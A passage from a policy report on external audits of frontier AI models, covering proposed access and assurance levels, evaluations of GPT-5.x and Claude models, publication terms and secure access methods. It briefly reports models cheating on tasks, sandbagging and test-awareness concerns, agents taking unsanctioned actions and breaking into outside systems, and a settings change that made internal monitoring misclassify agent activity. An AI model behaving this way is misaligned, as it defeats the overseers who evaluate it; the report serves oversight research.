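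The report also recommends giving auditors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. That gives a developer a reason to refuse requests that go beyond the agreed purpose. An auditor could argue that a necessary document falls within the minimum, but the developer usually sets the purpose. The report gives no figure for time or computing power, though it notes that full replication takes a lot of both. It leaves the task of writing clear access guidelines to future work.

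Individual companies have also written about outside testing. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, and it supports evaluators publishing in more detail after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Such a review can catch mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute a complaint about access before the public sees it. In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), with guidance on testing models' abilities and safeguards. Such guidance can shape expectations, but an evaluator would need a contract to enforce them.

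The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are vaguer. A company could invite no outside evaluators and still claim to have followed a phrase like "as appropriate", and an auditor who was invited couldn't use that phrase to show that a week of queries was too little.

### Guidance from government institutes

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), the network of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its guidance for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The guidance covers tests that software grades automatically. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, so the imaginary hacking test is outside its scope, although many of its practices would still apply.

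The guidance is for evaluators and doesn't set out what developers must provide. An auditor could still use it to show which recommended steps the developer's terms had made impossible. For example, the guidance advises evaluators to improve their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, since a score from the questions they practised on may be too high. As a rule of thumb, it suggests looking at two to five questions first, using 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final run. An auditor whose access ended during tuning would have no proper final score, and could cite the guidance to explain why.

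Evaluators should also compare early results with published scores, because a provider may run a faulty or weakened copy of a model without anyone noticing. An unreleased model may have no published scores, so the auditor would need the developer's internal ones. The guidance therefore supports a request for those scores, but it doesn't direct the developer to provide them.

It gives much less support to a request for more computing power. Evaluators should balance thoroughness against cost, and the network leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. A developer that sets a low rate limit could cite that uncertainty to defend it.

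The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators report with maximum transparency by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should still withhold sensitive details such as hazardous biological data. An auditor could cite the paper as a reason to publish its access terms, but not as a reason for the developer to improve them.

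### Putting the terms in writing

An auditor can complain more effectively if both sides agreed on the terms beforehand. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes conditions for joint tests by several countries' institutes. Organisers should write down the access terms, how long access lasts and how to renew it, and share these with all participants. The arrangement should last several years, and each participant should get the model and computing power directly, not only through the platform of whoever leads the exercise.

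The paper applies these conditions to Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents. Kenya had access through the exercise itself, but the public record doesn't say how long that access lasted or on what terms it could be renewed. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether Kenya's evaluators could repeat the test a month later, though the missing details don't prove that Kenya had too little access.

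*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators and developers sign an agreement covering access rights, the handling of information, independence and legal protection. It acknowledges that the two parties may not be able to foresee every form of access an evaluator will need. In the imaginary hacking test, the auditor might not think to ask for fine-tuning until the model had failed suspiciously often. If the contract contained only a fixed list of access rights, the auditor would have no grounds to object when the developer refused. A clause that let the auditor request more access, and required the developer to explain any refusal in writing, would at least create a record of the request and the reason for refusing it.

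Both sides also need to mean the same thing by words like "grey-box". RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has called for common language and access tiers, and Charnock and colleagues have drafted a set of access levels.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues' levels are cumulative, so AL2 includes everything in AL1, and AL3 includes everything in both.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
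|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, and filters the auditor can turn on and off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, output probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, and the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the auditor's own training objective, and direct use of the filters |
| Training data | Excluded topics, dual-use topics, and areas covered in safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it |
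| Deployment configuration | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Settings for tools, data connections and sampling | The design of the agent software |
| Internal tests | Short statements about the results | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, the design of the filters, and their error rates | Nothing | Filter thresholds, the data used to train refusals, and rules on employees' access |
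| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |

The proposal suggests AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 for a step change in abilities or a release decision that depends on the test results. According to the proposal, frontier companies can clearly provide AL2 today, because existing safeguards such as confidentiality agreements and API access can handle most of the remaining security risk.

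An auditor could use the table to show that access fell short, which is hard to do with a phrase like "sufficient technical access". For example, if a developer agrees to AL1 but gives the auditor only eight of the 20 business days listed, the auditor can point to the shortfall. However, the paper is inconsistent about how much time AL1 provides. Its text describes auditors at this level as having "minimal time", too little to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, while the table lists the same 20 days as for AL2. A contract that refers to AL1 should therefore also state the number of days.

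A single level can also leave out important details about an auditor's access. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to give deep access in one respect and shallow access in another. Because the levels are cumulative, an auditor who can fine-tune a model and see its output probabilities, but can't read its chain of thought, formally doesn't reach even AL1. That auditor might be better able to test for hidden knowledge than one with everything in AL1. The report should list the exceptions alongside the level.

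### Do the levels match the Code of Practice?

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Best practice is what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 corresponds to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They call AL1 the minimum the Code requires.

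If they are right, an auditor offered less than AL1 could argue that the developer wasn't following the Code. But the match is doubtful in places. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation and gives the example of fine-tuning, which AL1 doesn't include. The developer could use another method, but an auditor with only AL1 would often struggle to meet that standard when testing a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

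Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for kinds of model that often don't need an external evaluator. The Code exempts a model that is as safe as a suitable reference model, which could cover many minor updates. External evaluators will more often test new flagships, for which Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 or AL3.

AL1 doesn't describe what developers usually do, either. Its 20 business days come from the Code, and Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer would struggle to defend access below AL1 for a full assessment, but reaching AL1 doesn't show that the access was adequate.

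The evidence that AL2 represents the state of the art is mixed. Charnock and colleagues show that companies have offered fine-tuning, control over sampling and output probabilities, but several of their examples are ordinary customer products from 2023. These examples show that AL2 is feasible, not that an auditor has ever received everything it includes. AL2 requires no more disclosure about training data than AL1 does, because the researchers found no company that had disclosed more. Its training data requirements therefore reflect what companies have been willing to share, which may be well short of what research has shown to be useful.

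Charnock and colleagues place white-box access in AL3 because they knew of no external evaluators who had tried it on a closed model. But the Code's list of adequate access includes activations and gradients, "as appropriate". Apollo Research (2026) argues that models' awareness of being tested undermines both safety assurance, including for loss of control, and assessments like those the AI Act requires. Activations can reveal this awareness when the chain of thought doesn't, as they did with Mythos Preview. This is a reason to count white-box access as part of the state of the art for loss of control, even if it remains optional for a test of biological knowledge. The best argument for keeping white-box access in AL3 is that white-box tools have often helped less than fine-tuning in experiments, so a developer could reasonably dispute that every audit needs them.

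Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information about current access, that readers can interpret the Code differently, and that the levels will need updating. Their January 2026 paper predates several companies' promises to give evaluators access like that of employees. The AI Office hasn't adopted the levels, so an auditor can cite them to support an argument about the Code but not as its official meaning.

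### Four levels of assurance

AL1 to AL3 describe what a developer gives an auditor, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence the finished audit justifies.

- AAL-1 represents the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
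- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it looks at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction. The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems, procedures and risks.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

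AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Part of the difficulty is that a random sample of the company's tests is useful only if the company's list of them is complete. For AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company hadn't kept a second list. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and early trials of the methods this would require.

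Under the scheme, auditors should receive access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, decision records and staff in proportion to the audit's scope and the level of assurance it is meant to provide. If a company asks for AAL-2 but refuses to let the auditor see decision records, the auditor can report a lower level. This would give the company a reason to grant more access, even without a legal duty.

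This works only if auditors are willing to mark an audit down, and many depend on the company they audit for their next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the US. It could revoke the accreditation of audit firms that did poor work. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a more lenient auditor.

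The voluntary proposals come from a fairly small group of people. Aidan Homewood of the research organisation GovAI co-wrote AEF-1, the access levels and the assurance levels, and Stephen Casper of MIT worked on both sets of levels and the Audit Cards study. So agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### One audit on both scales

The table compares AL1 with the audit in the example access statement from the discussion of Audit Cards. That audit tested a model's hacking ability. The auditor had a helpful-only version of the model for 15 business days but couldn't fine-tune it.

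| Item | What the auditor received | What AL1 includes | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | One helpful-only checkpoint with all filters off | Several checkpoints, and filters the auditor can turn on and off | Partly |
| Chain of thought | Yes, in full | Yes | Yes |
| Internal tests | A summary without transcripts | Short statements about the results | Yes |
| Training data, deployment and safeguards | Nothing | Basic information on the first two, and more detail on the filters | No |
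| Time | 15 business days, two of them lost to an outage | At least 20 business days | No |

The audit falls short of AL1, and the auditor can show exactly where. The missing checkpoints would hardly affect a claim about what this version can do, but the missing days of access may explain why the auditor never ran the 20 longest tasks with larger budgets.

On the other scale, the audit would reach AAL-1 at best, because it covers only one ability of one model and the auditor has to trust the company's summary of its own tests.

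Suppose the developer repeats the audit and gives the auditor everything in AL2. The auditor can fine-tune the model and has much better evidence about whether it is hiding an ability. But the audit would probably still be at AAL-1, because the auditor knows nothing more about how the company makes decisions or whether its staff are using a more capable model. If the developer instead offers only AL1, but also opens its decision records, allows interviews and lets the auditor rerun a sample of its internal tests, the audit moves closer to AAL-2. Its access level stays the same, because the access levels don't cover decision records or interviews.

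The access levels also don't account for the 4 billion tokens. A developer could provide everything in AL3 and still limit each run to 5 million tokens, too few for some of the longest hacking tasks. Even with the highest access level, the auditor couldn't properly test the ability that the audit was about. To show that its access fell short, the auditor would have to rely on AEF-1's "sufficient technical access" and persuade the developer that a token limit can make access insufficient.

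## What auditors have been given in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic now tell some outside evaluators far more about their models than they did in early 2025, and both have agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. These changes mostly apply to a few organisations, and ordinary pre-release tests are still short.

### How access is arranged

Developers usually choose who tests their models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind picked outside organisations for their expertise and paid them for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute. Sometimes one employee starts the arrangement, as when a member of Anthropic's staff set up the three weeks in which a METR employee attacked the company's internal monitoring. In February 2026 METR instead tried a pilot risk assessment of its own design, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February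 to March 2026)* sets out the terms.

Outside testers don't need the developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published evaluations, and developers cooperated in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Testers can fine-tune such a model or study its activations, but they can't start before the release, and they learn nothing from the company about its internal tests.

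For unreleased models, auditors and developers normally agree on confidentiality first. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. To keep such agreements, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about the unreleased model and its developer, and they discuss it by codename.

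Payment arrangements vary. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large numbers of free tokens from them. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts nothing from others, and discloses which arrangement applied.

Evaluators also want to protect their test questions. Anthropic gives outside testers API settings that prevent it from storing the content. OpenAI offered the same for GPT-5 on request, where technically feasible. SecureBio shares some of its tasks with nobody and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training.

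Either side can usually decline or withdraw. In METR's pilot, a company could leave without any public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers of the report wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left. SecureBio reserves the right to decline a test if a developer offers too little protection against harmful use of it.

### Evaluations in 2025

METR warned in its April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 that the set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (quoted by Uuk). METR also had only limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

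When METR reported on GPT-5 in August, METR could read the model's reasoning and had OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist described earlier. OpenAI gave its outside testers early checkpoints as well as the versions it planned to launch, and at least one tester had a helpful-only version. But the outside tests ended after OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5 widely, so the full results came too late to influence the decision to use the model internally.

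Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Both were looking for misalignment, such as strategic deception, which is hard to test for with ready-made questions. They sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce and compared with its own results on the final model.

Some other developers allowed more time. One of Google DeepMind's testers had Gemini 2.5 Pro for three to five weeks, with the filters off and a higher query limit than customers get. Google staff then rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outsiders a helpful-only version of Grok 4 and more than five weeks of access. Those were among the best terms anyone described that year, but xAI didn't name the testers, so readers can't look up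 what they did with the access.

### SecureBio on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. OpenAI had switched off its biology filter, but the model still refused many requests. On a nine-task test of protein design, it refused so often that SecureBio had difficulty drawing conclusions from the remaining answers. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours in conversation with the checkpoints. Refusals kept two of them from establishing the extent of the model's knowledge in the areas of virology they knew best.

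The version SecureBio received had too many safeguards for measuring the model's ability, but its filter was switched off. Customers would get the model with the filter on, so SecureBio could reach no clear conclusion about how accurately the finished product would refuse. It also hadn't systematically tested whether a determined user could get round the model's refusals.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations on June 26, SecureBio also received a "railfree" version, OpenAI's name for a helpful-only model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task that involved evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The safeguarded version refused the task, so SecureBio could measure the model's ability only with the railfree version, which got the highest score SecureBio had ever recorded on it.

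SecureBio tested the finished product's safeguards separately, after the first customers had received the model in the limited release. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90 per cent for the best models on that test.

### METR on GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models

METR had access to the final and railfree versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and to its raw chain of thought, but still couldn't measure the model's ability reliably. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon on software tasks at a 50 per cent success rate, but the result depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same way.

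| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. More access to the model would not have fixed the tasks, but the company's information gave METR other evidence.

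METR's assessments of Anthropic's models also came to depend more on the company's evidence. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little extra information. It had too few sufficiently hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's ability. For Claude Mythos 5.1, announced in September, METR (2026) relied primarily on background knowledge and on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests, which it ran over ten business days with the model's reasoning visible. A company would find it hard to present a flattering selection across 212 benchmarks, but METR still had to trust that Anthropic had run them properly.

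METR also had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). That is half the time given in the EU Code of Practice's example, and too short even for access level AL1. However, METR learned things about Anthropic that none of the access levels cover.

METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 under two sets of terms. By September 23 it had written up its observations from API access, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR then examined an early version of the model, with far more internal information, in its October assessment of Anthropic. When METR (2026) published the first observations in November, it referred readers to the October assessment for its broader understanding. But because of Anthropic's redactions,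 the public can see less of the evidence behind that assessment.

### Six evaluations compared

The first table lists what the evaluators received. METR's pilot appears as one row, although it covered four companies.

| Evaluation | Time | Access to the model | Information | Computing power or amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and AISI, September 2025 | Less than a week | API access to a version from before release | Not stated | Not stated |
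| Internal models at four companies, METR, February to March 2026 | One-month assessment window | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chain of thought | Wide-ranging, including how each company used and monitored AI | Not stated in the summary |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio, April 2026 | Eight days | Two checkpoints, biology filter off | Not stated | Ten or more runs on most tests; 22 hours of conversation |
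| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, June 2026 | Not stated | Final and railfree versions, raw chain of thought | Set-up guide, questionnaire answers, benchmark scores, internal incidents | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio, June 2026 | Not stated in the summary | Several checkpoints, filters off, and a railfree version | Advice on getting the best performance | Seven benchmarks and manual testing |
| Claude Opus 5.5, METR, September 2026 | Ten business days | API access | Not stated in the opening summary | Five tasks |

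The second table covers what the evaluators could publish and what they left open.

| Evaluation | Publication terms | What the evaluator could not conclude, or did not try to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evaluators could publish after Anthropic's review and possible redactions | Whether low deception rates meant that the model was honest (Apollo Research) |
| Internal models at four companies | No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own non-public information | METR did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account |
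| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI could identify confidential information but not remove unfavourable findings | The full extent of the model's virology knowledge, and how well its safeguards would resist a determined user |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | OpenAI had to approve the text | A robust measurement of the model's ability |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio | The same as for GPT-5.5 | How well the safeguarded model would do on planning steps that it refused |
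| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off the final text | Whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and whether it was aligned |

METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol and SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 don't state a token budget or rate limit, so readers can't tell whether a larger budget would have changed the scores, as it did in AISI's hacking tests.

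### Who controls the published text

Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish since METR's first pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, whose results METR released in March 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did that work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would influence a release, and METR asked people not to call the work an audit.

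In 2025 OpenAI let testers publish freely about a released model if they had run their tests on the public version. They needed approval to publish anything based on earlier access. After OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report, METR removed some details, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

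The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were similar. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential material, and the check did not lead METR to change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The restriction mattered because METR's own measurement had failed and it was relying partly on scores from OpenAI.

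METR had negotiated better terms for its pilot a few months earlier. The four companies received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Each company could remove its own non-public information, and METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. This suggests that a company can influence a report even without a veto.

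The rights an evaluator negotiates for one project don't automatically apply to the next. Six months after the pilot, Anthropic could again edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, though METR had to agree to the final wording.

Companies also summarise the findings themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states in its opening summary that the model remains far from replacing the company's researchers, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". In a text that Anthropic printed in the same document, METR wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the summary could easily think that METR had confirmed more than it did.

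### What governments get

The published terms don't show that government institutes get deeper technical access than private evaluators. AISI had the same short period with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Apollo Research, and only three days with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5's safeguards and its hacking, biological and chemical abilities, alongside private testers such as SecureBio and METR.

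Governments have more influence than outside testers over how a model is released. Before launching the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and what the models could do. The government asked for a limited release, so OpenAI first gave the models to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. SecureBio or METR could have recommended the same, but nothing in their published terms obliged OpenAI to consider it.

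EU law also lets the European Commission demand a model's weights and have the developer's logging disabled, while a private evaluator has to negotiate for both. Private evaluators could share in these powers if the Commission appointed them as experts. METR already has a contract to advise the AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control, but its agreements with developers could count against it if the Commission wanted to appoint it to examine a particular model.

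### Whose access has deepened

METR has gained the most access of any outside auditor. It complained of limited information when it evaluated o3, but by spring 2026 it was reading the reasoning of unreleased models at four companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, METR had a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Updates*, on October 22, 2026, it published a report on OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks testing.

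The same month, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself, and it is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Apollo Research's team will spend four months inside OpenAI, after having less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

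SecureBio's access has deepened more narrowly, through the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Access to models' internals shows less sign of progress. The evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol and the recent Claude models worked through an API, and Apollo Research was still asking for access to activations and fine-tuning in May 2026. The disclosure counts showed that the public doesn't know what testers received from several developers outside this group.

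Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even employee-like access won't make METR an effective check, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

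METR has partial answers to the first two objections. It refuses payment from frontier AI companies and donations from their employees, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, which could pay for more staff. It has no such answer to the third. METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have the regulator's legal authority.

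## Security risks and ways to give deep access safely

An auditor with a copy of a model's weights, or with a helpful-only version of the model, has something that criminals, competitors and foreign governments would like to steal, so developers have good reason to limit access. But an auditor can examine a model in depth without holding a copy of it, and pilots at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have begun to show how.

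### The developers' case

Weights are the worst thing to lose because a developer can cancel an auditor's password but can't recall a stolen copy of the model. The thief can also remove the safeguards and pass the model on. Even if the auditor is trustworthy, an outsider could steal the weights through it. A small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a large developer, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways for attackers to get into an organisation.

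Charnock and colleagues describe several other risks. An auditor could work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, use a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack, leak a filter's weak points, or carry know-how to another developer.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for RUSI, collects real cases of similar harms. The table lists the case closest to each risk.

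| Risk | Closest documented case | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network | Theft through an auditor who never receives a copy |
| Inferring the design from outputs | Researchers extracted part of a commercial model by querying it | An auditor doing this during an evaluation |
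| Misuse of a helpful-only version | Criminals used WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that its creator built from an open model | An auditor, or someone with an auditor's password, misusing a helpful-only frontier model |
| Leaked safeguard details | A contractor left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models in an open folder, with no sign that anyone misused it | An attacker using an auditor's notes to get past a filter |
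| Knowledge carried to competitors | US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about its AI computing systems | An auditor passing on know-how, deliberately or not |

None of these cases involves an auditor of a closed frontier model. That is only mildly reassuring, because so few auditors have had deep access. The LLaMA leak is a good reason not to send weights to outsiders, but it has little relevance to arrangements where outsiders never receive them.

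Outside tests can also harm third parties. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during four days of hacking tests at AISI in July, which involved real external systems. In October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. Developers' own tests have gone wrong in similar ways, so the incidents are more a reason to improve containment for all tests than to keep auditors out.

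### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues also produced a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and AI company staff. Through the workshops and individual consultations, 39 experts contributed. Experts also reviewed drafts before RUSI published the report in May 2026. Google, which has an interest in how much access auditors get, supported the project. Even so, RUSI recommends in its summary that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

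The matrix has eight rows for kinds of access, from ordinary queries to the computers that run the model. Its eight columns cover risks such as theft, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. Most cells have one of three ratings:

- High: the access is a main means of causing the harm, which would be much harder without it.
- Medium: the access makes the harm meaningfully easier but isn't the main means.
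- Low: the access contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent.

The row "Model Internals (Read)" covers an auditor who wants to read a model's activations to see whether it recognises a test. The row's rating for model theft is high, because someone who can read the weights can copy them. To reduce this risk, Hurel and colleagues suggest measures such as systems that block exports, logs of each session, security screening of staff and a contractual duty to destroy data.

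But the same row covers weights, architecture and activations. An auditor who sees only activations can't simply copy the model, so the rating probably overstates the risk of this request. A high rating means that the access would greatly help a thief, not that theft is likely. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to reclassification.

Ordinary queries get a medium rating for theft risk, because a competitor can train an imitation on a model's answers. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. A developer that refuses white-box access therefore still faces some risk of theft by its paying customers.

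### Four ways to keep control of the weights

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the kinds of secure auditing infrastructure that are possible and the kinds in use. The table compares four approaches.

| | Interface to selected internals | On-site work | Secure enclave | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The auditor's prompts and requests for particular internal values | The auditors themselves | Encrypted weights, test questions and code from both sides | The weights and the test, on the developer's computers |
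| What the auditor can run | Any experiment the interface supports | Anything the company permits on its machines, plus interviews | Code that both sides have approved | A calculation agreed in advance |
| What comes out | Activations or scores, within limits | Notes and findings, which the company may screen | The agreed results | An answer, with proof of which model produced it |
| Whom the parties must trust | The developer, to run the right model and not keep the tests | The auditors, to keep secrets; the developer, to show its real systems | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the writers of the software | The mathematics, and whoever confirms that this is the model in use |
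| Main cost | Engineering work and slower runs | Staff time on both sides | Time to agree on terms and review code | Very heavy computation |

### Interfaces that return selected internals

With an interface of this kind, the model runs on computers the auditor doesn't control, and software determines which internal values the auditor receives. If a model has 60 layers that each produce 10,000 activations per token, a 1,000-token prompt generates 600 million activations (60 × 10,000 × 1,000). If the auditor only wants to know whether the model recognised a test, the interface could run the auditor's classifier on those activations and return a single score. That would reveal much less about the model's design, but the auditor couldn't explore the activations for anything unexpected.

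*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would run on protected hardware and check everything that leaves it. According to the paper, the hardware is ready, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested part of this idea. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the test for Tinfoil, whose enclave software it used. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors and used a tool from AISI to copy out activations. The protected hardware slowed the work by 33 to 38 per cent, compared with the usual 5 to 7 per cent.

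Most of the extra delay arose because the tool has to turn off a shortcut to copy the activations. The software that runs the model normally records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token, then replays them all at once. With the shortcut off, each instruction crosses an encrypted link separately.

The percentages leave out a larger slowdown, which comes from the tool itself. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool on ordinary hardware, and 2.168 seconds with the tool on protected hardware. Reading activations made the run about 3.5 times as long without encryption and nearly five times as long with it. At the slowest speed, an auditor could run only about a fifth as many prompts in the same time. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesign could recover some of the lost speed by keeping the shortcut for layers the auditor isn't reading.

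Pour Demain ran the model itself, so the test shows that the method is practical but doesn't show whether a developer would accept it for a secret model.

### On-site work

Auditors in a developer's offices can use sensitive systems without sending credentials over the internet. They can also find problems that no test of the model alone would reveal. When a METR employee examined Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify the activity of internal AI agents. The misclassified activity was then much less likely to be monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

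But being on site doesn't guarantee deep access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Other industries already let outsiders see secrets under supervision. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank, with read-only access to its systems. In US patent cases, reviewers read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

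*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a similar waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. A developer's own employees may be free to move to a competitor immediately, so they could be a greater risk than an evaluator under strict terms. This weakens the objection about know-how, though a waiting period doesn't prevent an evaluator from accidentally revealing something while working for another client.

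Supervised access takes time from the developer's engineers, lawyers, managers and security staff. The burden is probably heavier for auditors, because so few organisations can do the work and each has to take people off other projects. The security measures can also expose the auditor's methods. If an auditor must use a developer's laptop that records everything, the developer may be able to see the tests.

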